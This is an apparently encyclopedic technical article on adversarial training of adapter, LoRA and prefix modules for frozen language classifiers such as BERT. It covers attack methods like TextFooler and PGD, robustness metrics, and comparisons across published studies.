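# Adversarial training with adapter modules for natural language processing models

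## Adapters, adversarial text and adversarial training

Adversarial training with adapter modules is a method for making a language model harder to fool. It freezes the model's original weights and trains a small added module, called an adapter, on text altered to cause mistakes. The method combines two lines of research that developed separately. Adversarial training began with image classifiers in the mid-2010s, and adapters reached language processing in 2019.

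The models are mostly transformers, neural networks that turn each word or word-piece into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sub-layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward sub-layer, which processes each position separately. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the usual test case. Its base version has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and about 110 million parameters, or weights.

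Pretraining on a large body of text sets a model's weights for general use. Fine-tuning then adjusts all of them for one task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, which produces a complete new model for each task. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small share of the parameters. A pretrained network is called frozen if its weights stay fixed during this training.

### Adapters, LoRA and prefixes

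An adapter is a small trainable module added to a frozen model. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, brought the idea from computer vision into language processing with what is now known as the bottleneck adapter. It receives a vector $h$ of width $d$ and returns

$$h + W_{up}\, f(W_{down}\, h)$$

The matrix $W_{down}$ maps $h$ to a much shorter vector of width $m$ (the bottleneck), $f$ is a simple nonlinear function, and $W_{up}$ maps the result back to width $d$. Because the module then adds $h$ to this result, it passes its input through almost unchanged if both matrices start near zero, and the frozen model at first behaves almost as it did without the module. Houlsby and colleagues found that training can fail when the starting values are too far from zero.

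Their design has two adapters in every transformer layer, one after the attention sub-layer and one after the feed-forward sub-layer. Each acts on the sub-layer's output before the transformer adds back that sub-layer's input and normalises the sum. Later designs use fewer adapters. A single adapter after the feed-forward sub-layer performs about as well as the pair, according to the survey *Adapter-based Approaches to Knowledge-enhanced Language Models* (2024).

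One bottleneck adapter has $2md + d + m$ parameters, counting the two matrices and a bias vector for each. For BERT-base with a bottleneck of 64, that is 99,136 parameters. Each of the 12 layers has two adapters, so the 24 adapters have 2,379,264 parameters in total, roughly 2% of the model. Houlsby and colleagues give the formula as a count "per layer", but it covers one adapter, and their layers have two. They also train the normalisation parameters and the final classification layer for each task, which adds little to the total.

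LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds nothing between the sub-layers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, take a weight matrix $W_0$ that already exists in the model, freeze it, and learn a correction to it, so that the matrix in use becomes

$$W_0 + BA$$

$B$ is tall and thin, $A$ is short and wide, and their product has the same shape as $W_0$. The inner dimension they share is the rank, $r$. $B$ starts at zero, so here too the model begins training unchanged. For a matrix with $n_{in}$ inputs and $n_{out}$ outputs, this reduces the number of trainable parameters from $n_{in}n_{out}$ to $r(n_{in} + n_{out})$, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out. A 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 entries, while a rank-8 correction to it has 12,288 trainable parameters.

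*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a prefix, a sequence of vectors placed ahead of the text. Li and Liang add these vectors at every layer, and later positions attend to them as if they were words. Training the vectors directly proved unstable, so during training Li and Liang generate them from a smaller matrix through an auxiliary network, then discard the network and keep only the vectors.

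The table gives these counts for BERT-base. The LoRA row assumes corrections to the query and value attention matrices in each layer, and the prefix row assumes ten positions at every layer, each with a key vector and a value vector.

| Module | Trainable parameters | Share of 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck adapters, width 64 | 2,379,264 | 2.2% |
| Bottleneck adapters, width 256 | 9,461,760 | 8.6% |
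| LoRA, rank 8 | 294,912 | 0.3% |
| Prefix, length 10 | 184,320 | 0.2% |

Sizes vary widely, so anyone comparing "adapters" with "LoRA" at default settings may really be comparing two sizes. The word "adapter" is also used loosely. *Adapters* (2023), the paper behind a widely used software library, applies it to all methods that train a small set of parameters and freeze the rest of the model, including LoRA and prefix tuning.

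### Adversarial text

An adversarial example is an input altered within stated limits so that the model errs while the correct label stays the same. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, give a sentence from a film review:

> The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality.

Their attack program, TextFooler, turned it into this:

> The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality.

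Both versions are plainly unfavourable. MIT News reported in 2020 that the classifier under attack got the first right, but three substitutions were enough to make it get the second wrong. The classifier was an older recurrent network, not BERT.

Attacks differ in what they may change. Some swap words for near-synonyms, others misspell words or shuffle their characters, and the amount of change is usually limited. Jin and colleagues name three conditions that the altered text should meet: people should still give it the same label, its meaning should stay close to the original, and it should read as natural, grammatical language. Their program enforces the second condition by requiring a similarity score above a threshold, and approximates the third by keeping each word's part of speech.

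Automatic checks of this kind let some bad examples through. When Jin and colleagues had people label original and altered sentences, the two labels agreed for 92% of film-review sentences. Agreement was 85% on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first implies the second. Ordinary disagreement between readers may explain some of the shortfall, but not all of it. For example, a sentence about a running kid implies "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running", so replacing "kid" with the apparent synonym "girl" changes the right answer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), which is more critical, sorts the conditions into semantics, grammaticality, overlap with the original text, and non-suspicion, meaning that a reader should not notice any tampering. In its human surveys, examples from TextFooler and one other synonym attack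 often failed on semantics and non-suspicion.

Clumsy adversarial text is good enough if only a spam filter processes the message, but it may not be if a person reads it afterwards. *Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) studies suspicion as a property in its own right. A change in meaning is worse for training than clumsy wording, because adversarial training gives the altered sentence the original's label, so the model learns a mistake.

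### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the goal of adversarial training in the form that most later work uses. Their subject was images:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The loss $L$ grows as the model's prediction gets worse. $\delta$ is the alteration to the input, and $S$ is the set of permitted alterations. The inner maximum represents the attack, which finds the permitted alteration that raises the current model's loss the most. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over input-label pairs drawn from the data distribution $D$. The outer minimum represents the defence, which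 looks for parameters that keep that average low.

If that loss were close to zero for every input, no permitted alteration would fool the model. This guarantee holds only for the set $S$, and only if the inner maximum can be found. In practice, an attack algorithm finds a damaging alteration that may not be the most damaging one.

The formula needs two changes to apply to adapters and text. First, when the model is frozen, $\theta$ splits into the fixed weights $\theta_0$ and the module's weights $\phi$, and the outer minimum is taken over $\phi$ alone. The inner maximum still depends on the complete model, so the module has to compensate for weaknesses in the frozen weights. Second, because words cannot be shifted by small numerical amounts, $S$ becomes either a set of permitted rewritings of the sentence or a set of small shifts to the word vectors (embedding perturbations), which need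 not correspond to any real text.

Most practical recipes keep some ordinary training in the mix:

$$\alpha\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The first term is the loss on the clean input, and the second is the loss on its adversarial version. The clean term is included because adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. The weight $\alpha$ ranges from 0 (adversarial inputs only) to 1 (normal training). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a version of this loss for image classifiers, with a fast one-step attack in place of the exact maximum. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and tried no other value because their first guess worked. Nguyen and Le (2024), in *Adapters Mixup*, state the loss in the form above for text classifiers.

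Goodfellow and colleagues continually regenerated their adversarial examples as the model changed. Generating them only once takes less computation, and Jin and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment. They collected altered training sentences that fooled BERT, added them to the training data, retrained BERT from scratch and attacked it again. BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on film-review sentences and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI, so the retrained model still misclassified more than four in five examples on both datasets.

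"Adversarial training" can also mean a different technique, in which a model learns internal representations from which a second network cannot recover some attribute, such as the author's gender or the domain of the text. "Robustness" also has more than one meaning. *Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2023) compares how well models using adapters, LoRA and prefixes detect inputs unlike their training data, with no attacker involved.

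### Clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and attack success rate

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test sentences correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. An attack is then run on only those 90 sentences, and for 54 of them it finds an alteration that changes the classifier's label from right to wrong. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test inputs that the classifier labels correctly after an attack made against that specific model. Here it is 36%, because 36 of the 100 sentences are still labeled correctly. The attack success rate is the share of attacked sentences whose label changed, which is 54 out of 90, or 60%.

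Accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate. A classifier with 90% clean accuracy and a 60% attack success rate therefore has an accuracy under attack of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, or 36%. A classifier with 60% clean accuracy and a 40% attack success rate would also end at 36%, so any one of these three measures alone is of little use for comparing classifiers.

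The denominator of the success rate needs watching too. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, define the rate once over the whole test set and once over only the sentences the model had right. In their test of BERT on 100 sentences, the model got 48 right and TextFooler flipped 45 of these. The second definition gives 93.75%, the figure they report, and the first would give 45%. (As evidence about BERT the test is worth little, since 48% on a two-way choice is no better than guessing.)

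Jin and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences fell from 86.0% on clean text to 11.5% under an attack that changed about a sixth of the words. Accuracy under attack can vary greatly with the type and strength of the attack.

### Why train a module and not the whole model

Adapters were originally meant to save storage. Full fine-tuning needs nine copies of BERT to cover the nine datasets of GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. With adapters, Houlsby and colleagues needed only 1.3 times the parameters of one copy, and their average score was 80.0, compared with 80.4 for full fine-tuning. The storage saving grows with the size of the model. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the storage needed for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They estimated that a hundred adapted versions would take up about 354 gigabytes, compared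 with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

An organisation may already be running several products on one network, and retraining that network to resist attacks on one product would change its behaviour in all the others. An adapter module leaves the shared weights unchanged. It also suits a defence that needs frequent updates. Nguyen and Le object to ordinary adversarial training partly because each new kind of attack requires retraining the entire model again.

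An operator can remove a module if the defence turns out to harm clean accuracy. To remove a prefix, the operator stops prepending it to the text. With LoRA, if the operator has merged the correction into the frozen matrix, subtracting $BA$ recovers $W_0$. Removing bottleneck adapters restores the original network only if the operator also puts back the old normalisation parameters and classification layer.

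Each of these methods has drawbacks. Bottleneck adapters add steps that the hardware must run in sequence. On GPT-2 medium, Hu and colleagues measured a slowdown of 2 to 3% for large batches of long texts, but 21 to 30% for single short ones. Merged LoRA adds no delay, but merging makes it awkward to serve inputs for different tasks in one batch. A prefix uses up part of the text length the model can handle.

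Adapters reduce computation less than they reduce the number of trained parameters, and the savings may be smaller still in adversarial training. LoRA training on GPT-3 ran only about a quarter faster than full fine-tuning, because each step still passes through the whole frozen network. The attack also has to run the whole network. TextFooler queried BERT an average of 166 times for a one-sentence film review and 1,134 times for a long one, and using a smaller module does not reduce the number of queries.

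A more basic doubt is whether adapters have enough capacity for adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues found that image networks need to be considerably larger to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images well. They trained all the weights in those networks, so the finding does not carry over directly to two million trainable weights attached to 110 million frozen ones. But it suggests that an adapter large enough for a task on clean text could be too small for the same task on adversarial text.

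## Choosing which parameters to train, and how robust they are before adversarial training

The proper baseline for an adversarially trained adapter is the same adapter trained only on clean text. Comparing it with an ordinary fine-tuned model changes both the training text and the choice of trainable parameters. That comparison overstates the benefit of adversarial training if freezing most of the network makes it harder to fool, and understates the benefit if freezing makes it easier to fool. The published evidence on the effect of freezing is mixed, and little of it concerns bottleneck adapters.

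### A bottleneck adapter trained on clean text

Han, Pang and Wu (2021), in *Robust Transfer Learning with Pretrained Language Models through Adapters*, argued that adapters make BERT more stable to train and harder to attack. They put bottleneck adapters into BERT-base and trained them in two stages. In the first stage, task-specific pretraining, the model predicts hidden words in the task's text, as in its original pretraining, without using the task's labels. The second stage is ordinary fine-tuning on the labels.

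The first stage makes a large difference on some tasks. On CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, adapters scored 49.2 with fine-tuning alone and 64.9 with both stages, while full fine-tuning scored 56.5. On SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, all three set-ups reached about 92% accuracy, within a point of each other. The fully fine-tuned BERT seems to have had no first stage, so the comparison favours the adapters.

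Han and colleagues tested robustness on SST-2 with PWWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms. It ranks the words of a sentence by how much each one matters to the classifier and how far its best synonym lowers the probability of the correct label, then replaces words in that order until the classifier's prediction changes. They plotted the attack success rate against the number of epochs (passes through the data) of task-specific pretraining, for BERT with and without adapters. The attack succeeded less often against the model with adapters, but they give no numbers for this result in the text.

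Neither stage used altered text, so the experiment involved no adversarial training and concerns only what adapters do by themselves. The evidence for robustness is one attack on one dataset. The adapters were trained for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001, and the fully fine-tuned model for 10 epochs at 0.00002. Both settings are normal, but because they differ, freezing may not explain the whole difference between the curves.

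The evidence on stability is better. Han and colleagues trained each model ten times on RTE, a small dataset of sentence pairs, changing only the random seed, and the scores varied much less with adapters. The benefit was smaller on MNLI, a much larger dataset. Stability also helps later experiments, because a real gain from adversarial training is easier to see when the baseline doesn't vary by several points between runs.

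### The argument that freezing preserves robustness

Han and colleagues conjecture that full fine-tuning may overfit the whole network to the task, so that a small change in the input changes the prediction. By contrast, an adapter only adds a correction to features that the frozen network still computes.

*How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller version of the argument. Pretraining on a great deal of text produces general features, some of which still work when the wording changes. Fine-tuning moves the weights away from their pretrained values and loses some of those features, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Adversarial fine-tuning should lose more, since adversarial text is unlike the pretraining text and training on it often takes several times as many steps. In Dong and colleagues'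 experiments on IMDB, a dataset of long film reviews, the weights kept moving further from their pretrained values during adversarial fine-tuning, and they ended up further away when the loss put more emphasis on robustness.

If this is right, freezing the pretrained weights might help, because frozen weights cannot drift. Dong and colleagues did not test this directly, since they fully fine-tuned every model and used no adapters. The closest they came was adding a penalty to adversarial training based on the distance from the pretrained weights. They tested it on two models (BERT and RoBERTa, a later model with the same architecture), two datasets (IMDB and SNLI) and two synonym attacks (PWWS and one based on a genetic algorithm). The penalty raised accuracy under attack in two of these eight comparisons and lowered it in six. Mixout, which randomly resets weights to their pretrained values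 during training, did better, with small gains in seven comparisons and a tie in the other.

Their own method, RIFT, does not constrain the weights. It trains the fine-tuned model to keep its output features informative about the pretrained model's features for the same text. RIFT raised accuracy under attack in all eight comparisons, by 0.9 to 3.2 points. Retaining features therefore worked better than staying close to the pretrained weights, which weakens the case for adapters. Adapter training freezes the pretrained weights, but the adapter in each layer changes the features, and ordinary adapter training does not prevent the final features from moving far from the pretrained model's.

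Retention also has a modest effect compared with adversarial training itself. BERT's accuracy on IMDB under the PWWS attack was 40.7% after standard fine-tuning, 68.3% after adversarial fine-tuning and 70.1% with RIFT. Too much retention lowered accuracy, which fell to 69.5% when Dong and colleagues tripled the weight on the RIFT term.

Some independent evidence suggests that fine-tuning reduces robustness. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) found in experiments that transfer learning often makes models more vulnerable to attack, and that larger models are less affected. But changes to the pretrained weights may not be the cause. According to Athina AI's summary of *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, models become more robust if fine-tuning stays close to the pretraining task and adds no untrained parameters. A standard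 classifier adds a final layer that starts from random values. Adapters normally come with such a layer too, so on this account, freezing the rest of the network would not remove this source of vulnerability.

### Prefix-tuning: a frozen model that attacks still fool

Yang and Liu (2022), in *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification*, provide the clearest counterexample. They trained prefixes of length 10 for GPT-2 medium on clean text and kept the model's weights frozen. On SST-2, accuracy fell from 92.5% on clean text to 16.6% under PWWS, 8.8% under TextBugger (which mixes character and word edits), and 1.9% under VIPER (which swaps characters for similar-looking ones). In one of their examples, changing the first "m" of "remember", or one like it, to a "k" turned a positive prediction negative.

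Other datasets showed smaller but still large drops. Under the PWWS attack, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 43.0% on AG's News, where the task is to sort news items by topic, and from 72.5% to 25.5% on SNLI.

Freezing is therefore not enough to make a classifier robust. The frozen GPT-2 kept whatever robust features it had acquired in pretraining, yet replacing a few words with synonyms could still change its predictions when it was used with the prefix. The result is also evidence against the new final layer being the only cause of poor robustness, because Yang and Liu's classifier doesn't have one. GPT-2 produces the label as its next word, using its original output layer. These figures don't show whether prefixes are less robust than full fine-tuning, which would require comparing the two on the same model.

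### Comparisons with full fine-tuning

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Look Within or Look Beyond?*, compared full fine-tuning with methods that train fewer parameters and concluded that full fine-tuning is more robust. They trained models on clean text with full fine-tuning, LoRA, prefixes and several other methods, including BitFit, which trains only the bias vectors. They then measured accuracy on AdvGLUE, a set of altered inputs for the GLUE tasks, and on an adversarial version of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Both test sets are fixed, so the study did not attack the trained models directly. They did not include bottleneck adapters in these tests.

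They also offer a theoretical argument. Full fine-tuning ends near a point where the loss is flat in every direction, so a small shift $\Delta\theta$ changes it only through the curvature $H$. A small module reaches a point that is flat only in the directions it can train. A shift $\epsilon$ then has a part $\epsilon_{\parallel}$ within those directions and a part $\epsilon_{\perp}$ outside them, which acts through the remaining slope:

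$$\Delta L_{full} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^{T} H \Delta\theta, \qquad \Delta L_{module} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon_{\parallel}^{T} H_{\Phi}^{+}\epsilon_{\parallel} + \epsilon_{\perp}^{T}\nabla_{\theta}L$$

Here $H_{\Phi}^{+}$ represents the curvature along the module's own directions. The slope term can be negative, so Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the second change is always larger does not follow. A bigger problem is that the theorem concerns shifts to the weights, while an attacker changes the input, so it gives little reason to expect any particular result on adversarial text.

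The table compares Liu and colleagues' results for the three main methods with those of the two earlier studies. The figures are percentages and show accuracy for classification and the F1 score (overlap with the correct answer) for SQuAD.

| Trained parameters | Model | Attack or test set | Clean | Adversarial | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck adapters | BERT-base | PWWS on SST-2 | 92.8 | Lower attack success rate than full fine-tuning | Han and colleagues |
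| Prefix | GPT-2 medium | PWWS on SST-2 | 92.5 | 16.6 | Yang and Liu |
| All | RoBERTa-base | AdvGLUE | 88.7 | 36.6 | Liu and colleagues |
| LoRA, rank 8 | RoBERTa-base | AdvGLUE | 90.0 | 30.9 | Liu and colleagues |
| Prefix | RoBERTa-base | AdvGLUE | 86.9 | 34.7 | Liu and colleagues |
| All | RoBERTa-large | AdvGLUE | 91.4 | 53.8 | Liu and colleagues |
| LoRA, rank 8 | RoBERTa-large | AdvGLUE | 92.5 | 52.3 | Liu and colleagues |
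| Prefix | RoBERTa-large | AdvGLUE | 91.4 | 55.3 | Liu and colleagues |
| All | RoBERTa-base | Adversarial SQuAD | 89.9 | 79.2 | Liu and colleagues |
| LoRA, rank 8 | RoBERTa-base | Adversarial SQuAD | 87.0 | 77.3 | Liu and colleagues |
| Prefix | RoBERTa-base | Adversarial SQuAD | 87.6 | 74.5 | Liu and colleagues |

Liu and colleagues report average adversarial scores for RoBERTa-large on AdvGLUE of 55.4 with full fine-tuning and 54.0 with LoRA, but their six task scores average 53.8 and 52.3. Their average for prefixes, 55.3, matches its task scores. Either the averages or some of the task scores contain an error. Full fine-tuning narrowly beats prefixes on the printed averages but loses to them on the recalculated ones, so these results cannot support a ranking of the two.

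On RoBERTa-base, full fine-tuning leads prefixes only because of one task, RTE, where it scored 41.8% on the adversarial examples against 25.9% for prefixes. Without RTE, prefixes score slightly higher, with 36.4% against 35.5%. LoRA trails full fine-tuning more clearly, by almost six points, despite a higher clean accuracy.

On SQuAD, full fine-tuning scored somewhat higher than LoRA, by about the same margin on adversarial questions as on clean ones. RoBERTa-base lost 10.7 points on the adversarial questions with full fine-tuning and 9.7 with LoRA, while RoBERTa-large lost 9.4 points with either method.

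Ajinkya More's 2025 master's thesis at Purdue University reached the opposite conclusion to Liu and colleagues. *Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) cites the thesis as evidence that methods such as LoRA withstand noise and adversarial changes better than full fine-tuning does. The paper reports the finding in one sentence, without giving figures or naming the models or attacks, so it is hard to compare with the results in the table.

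Cohen and colleagues found that modules trained on clean data can be fragile even without an attacker. They trained bottleneck adapters, BitFit and LoRA on Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' questions with 77 possible intents, and tested them on questions with randomly swapped words. With fewer than 1,000 training examples, or at most about 13 per intent, accuracy on these noisy questions fell by more than 50% in some cases. Some of that drop must come from the lack of data rather than the swapped words.

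Results differ again for unfamiliar inputs. Cho and colleagues found that LoRA, adapters and prefixes all detected unfamiliar banking questions better than full fine-tuning did on GPT-J, the largest model they tested, but this isn't evidence about robustness to attacks. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine Tuning*, Li (2025) found that robustness for images also depends on which parameters are trained.

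### Which module to choose when adversarial training is to follow

A module that is fragile after clean training may still respond well to adversarial training. Cohen and colleagues compared clean training with adversarial training on embedding perturbations, using a small part of Banking77 and DeBERTa-v3, a more recent relative of BERT. Averaged over clean questions and three kinds of random word noise, adversarial training added 19.6 points of accuracy for LoRA, 12.8 for BitFit and 9.7 for bottleneck adapters, but only 0.9 for full fine-tuning. They suggest that a small set of trainable parameters keeps the adversarial signal focused, while full fine-tuning overfits to the adversarial examples.

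These gains need careful reading because a method that starts badly has more room to improve. LoRA improved by 23.6 points on clean questions, which suggests that plain LoRA had done poorly on so little data. Every method gained more on clean questions than on noisy ones, so the gap between the two widened. Adversarial training seems to have made these classifiers better in general without making them less sensitive to noise.

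LoRA still has practical advantages. Cho and colleagues found it the most stable method to train, and it adds no delay once merged into the model. Its weak point is its AdvGLUE result. A higher rank may not help, since Liu and colleagues' adversarial SQuAD scores for RoBERTa-base were 77.3, 77.9 and 77.0 at ranks 8, 16 and 32. However, they trained on clean text, and adversarial training may need more capacity.

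Bottleneck adapters are the only modules with direct evidence of lower attack success than full fine-tuning, though that evidence is thin. Their larger size is an advantage if adversarial training needs extra capacity. Nguyen and Le used them in their experiments on mixing clean and adversarial modules, so anyone following that work can compare results without changing the module.

Prefixes are the smallest of the three and did better than LoRA on AdvGLUE, but they are the hardest to train. Prefix results fluctuated severely in Cho and colleagues' tests. Yang and Liu got poor accuracy when they trained prefixes with some forms of adversarial training, which they attributed to the difficulty of optimising so few parameters. Anyone who chooses a prefix for its small size should train it with several random seeds before attributing a gain to the adversarial examples.

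## Making the adversarial examples

The attack used in adversarial training can either rewrite each training sentence or shift its word vectors. Rewriting produces sentences that a real attacker could send, but finding each one is slow. Shifting the vectors is faster, since it takes only a few passes through the network, but the shifted vectors rarely correspond to any text. With either method, the attack can run once before training or repeatedly as the adapter changes.

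### Rewriting the text

TextFooler, the attack from Jin and colleagues, needs no access to the model's weights or gradients. It submits sentences and reads back the predicted label and the scores. For a sentence $X$ with correct label $Y$, it has four steps:

1. Rank the words by importance. The program deletes each word $w_i$ in turn and measures how far the score $F_Y$ of the correct label falls: $I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$. If the deletion changes the predicted label, the rise in the new label's score is added. Words such as "the" and "when" then drop out of the ranking.
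2. Propose substitutes for the most important word. These are its 50 nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors designed for finding synonyms, as long as their cosine similarity to the word is above 0.7 (identical directions score 1).
3. Filter the substitutes. Each must have the same part of speech as the original word. The program then puts it into the sentence and discards it if a separate sentence encoder rates the new sentence as too different in meaning.
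4. Replace the word. If any remaining substitute flips the label, the program picks the one that best preserves the sentence's meaning and stops. If none does, it keeps the substitute that lowers the correct label's score the most and returns to step 2 with the next word. The attack fails if it runs out of words.

Suppose a classifier gives the review about "impossibly contrived situations" a score of 0.90 for "negative". Deleting "contrived" lowers the score to 0.60, and deleting "characters" lowers it to 0.88. Their importances are 0.30 and 0.02, so the attack starts with "contrived".

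Most of the attack's strength comes from ranking the words. When Jin and colleagues replaced randomly chosen words instead, BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. The similarity filter weakens the attack but makes its output more usable. Without the filter, accuracy fell to 6.2%, but the program changed "melrose place" to "melrose mise" instead of "melrose spot", which it chose with the filter.

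Some errors still get through the filter, such as "one man testify the ransom money to the other", where "testify" replaces "shows". An ambiguity in the method may be one cause. In their text, Jin and colleagues compare each new sentence with the original, but in their pseudocode they compare it with the version altered so far. With the second comparison, several small changes in meaning could add up to a large one and still pass the filter.

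Other attacks keep the same outline and change one or two steps. When ranking words, PWWS also counts the effect of each word's best synonym, so it doesn't start with words that have no good synonym. BAE masks a word and uses BERT to predict substitutes, which fit the context but may not mean the same thing. DeepWordBug misspells words by changing individual characters. TextBugger mixes character and word edits, and can use the model's gradients when they are available. A2T, which was designed to be fast enough for training, uses gradients to find the word whose vector affects the loss most, then replaces it with a synonym.

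### Shifting the word vectors

An embedding perturbation is a matrix $\delta$ added to the matrix $X$ of a sentence's word vectors. The standard way to find a damaging one is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which despite its name climbs the loss when used as an attack. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, write one step as

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|_F \le \epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \eta\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|_F}\right)$$

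Here $g(\delta_t)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. Dividing it by its length leaves only the direction, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The radius of the ball around the original vectors is $\epsilon$. If the step lands outside this ball, the projection $\Pi$ shrinks the perturbation until it lies on the surface. The length $\|\cdot\|_F$ is computed over all the entries in the matrix, so $\epsilon$ limits the total perturbation across all the words in the sentence.

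In this example, a word has the two-dimensional vector $(0.50, 0.20)$, the limit is $\epsilon = 0.1$ and the step size is $\eta = 0.1$. The current perturbation is $(0.06, 0.01)$ and the gradient is $(3, 4)$.

- The gradient has length 5, so its direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the step is $(0.06, 0.08)$.
- Adding the step gives $(0.12, 0.09)$, which has length 0.15 and lies outside the ball.
- The projection multiplies it by $0.1/0.15$, giving $(0.08, 0.06)$.
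- The network now receives $(0.58, 0.26)$ in place of $(0.50, 0.20)$.

If the loss is roughly linear in this region, the new perturbation raises it by $3(0.08) + 4(0.06) = 0.48$. The old perturbation raised it by 0.22, and the maximum for any perturbation in the ball is 0.50. One step can therefore come close to the maximum when the loss is nearly linear.

Ordinary PGD training takes $K$ such steps and trains the model only on the final perturbation. FreeLB trains on the intermediate ones too. The backward pass that computes the gradient for $\delta$ can also compute the gradient for the weights, so FreeLB collects these at every step and applies their average once. For an adapter with weights $\phi$ on a frozen model $\theta_0$, the update with learning rate $\lambda$ would be

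$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \nabla_{\phi} L(\theta_0, \phi, X+\delta_t, y)$$

An earlier method updated the weights after every ascent step. Zhu and colleagues object that each perturbation then comes from the gradient of a model that has already changed. FreeLB avoids this by updating the weights only after all $K$ steps. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, causes a similar problem because each step attacks a slightly different network. Zhu and colleagues therefore keep the same parts switched off for all $K$ steps, which raised RoBERTa-large's score on CoLA from 69.3 to 71.1. The same precaution makes sense when training an adapter with dropout active in the frozen layers.

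Freezing also keeps the size of $\epsilon$ fixed relative to the word vectors. Adapter training normally leaves these vectors unchanged, whereas full fine-tuning could make them longer, which would weaken an attack with the same $\epsilon$.

Zhu and colleagues mainly wanted better accuracy on ordinary text, and FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall GLUE score from 78.3 to 79.4. They measured robustness only by the largest rise in loss within a small ball around each sentence's word vectors. FreeLB had the smallest rise on all three datasets they used, but they did not test it against attacks that rewrite text.

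### Preparing examples once or remaking them

An adversarial example exploits a weakness in one version of a model. As training proceeds, the adapter learns to classify that example correctly, so the example is no longer close to the worst case that the training objective requires. The updated adapter has other weaknesses, and the set prepared before training doesn't contain examples of them.

A prepared set of adversarial examples may give little protection. In Jin and colleagues' retraining experiment, accuracy under a fresh attack rose by only a few points, although the attack had to change 21.0% of the words in film-review sentences instead of 16.7%. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, also describe the gains from adversarial training as quite limited, and attribute this to the limited number of examples.

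Many examples that fool one model don't fool another. Jin and colleagues collected altered IMDB reviews that BERT misclassified and gave them to two older networks, which classified 84.1% and 85.1% correctly. Examples transferred better on SNLI, where the other two models got 58.2% and 54.6% right. Wang and colleagues found that a single random rewrite, such as swapping in synonyms or translating the text into another language and back, stopped over half of adversarial examples from working. Two stages of one adapter's training resemble each other much more than BERT resembles an older network, so examples made at one stage probably stay useful for longer than these figures suggest.

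At the start of training, an adapter barely changes the frozen model's output and its classification layer is random, so there is no working classifier to attack. Examples prepared in advance must therefore come from a classifier trained earlier. An adapter trained on clean data with the same frozen model seems a better choice than a fully fine-tuned BERT, because its weaknesses should be closer to those of the adapter that will be trained on the examples.

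Examples prepared before training can be reused across many training runs, and people can check them for wrong labels. Some methods, including PlugAT, which trains a robust module on a frozen classifier, filter the examples automatically. A compromise is to remake the set after each pass through the data. Embedding perturbations take so little compute that trainers usually remake them at every update.

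### The cost of the inner loop

Training a layer involves three calculations of roughly equal size: the forward pass, the gradient for the layer's input, and the gradient for its weights. Freezing the weights removes the need for the weight gradient. The input gradient is still needed to backpropagate through the frozen layers to the adapters below them, and to the word vectors if the attack perturbs them.

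The table lists these calculations for one update, with a forward pass as one unit. The totals exclude the adapter's own computation, which is small, and are based on the assumption that PGD does not compute weight gradients during its ascent steps.

| Training method | Full fine-tuning | Adapter | Adapter, relative to clean adapter training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 3 | 2 | 1× |
| PGD, one ascent step | 5 | 4 | 2× |
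| PGD, three ascent steps | 9 | 8 | 4× |
| FreeLB, three steps | 9 | 6 | 3× |

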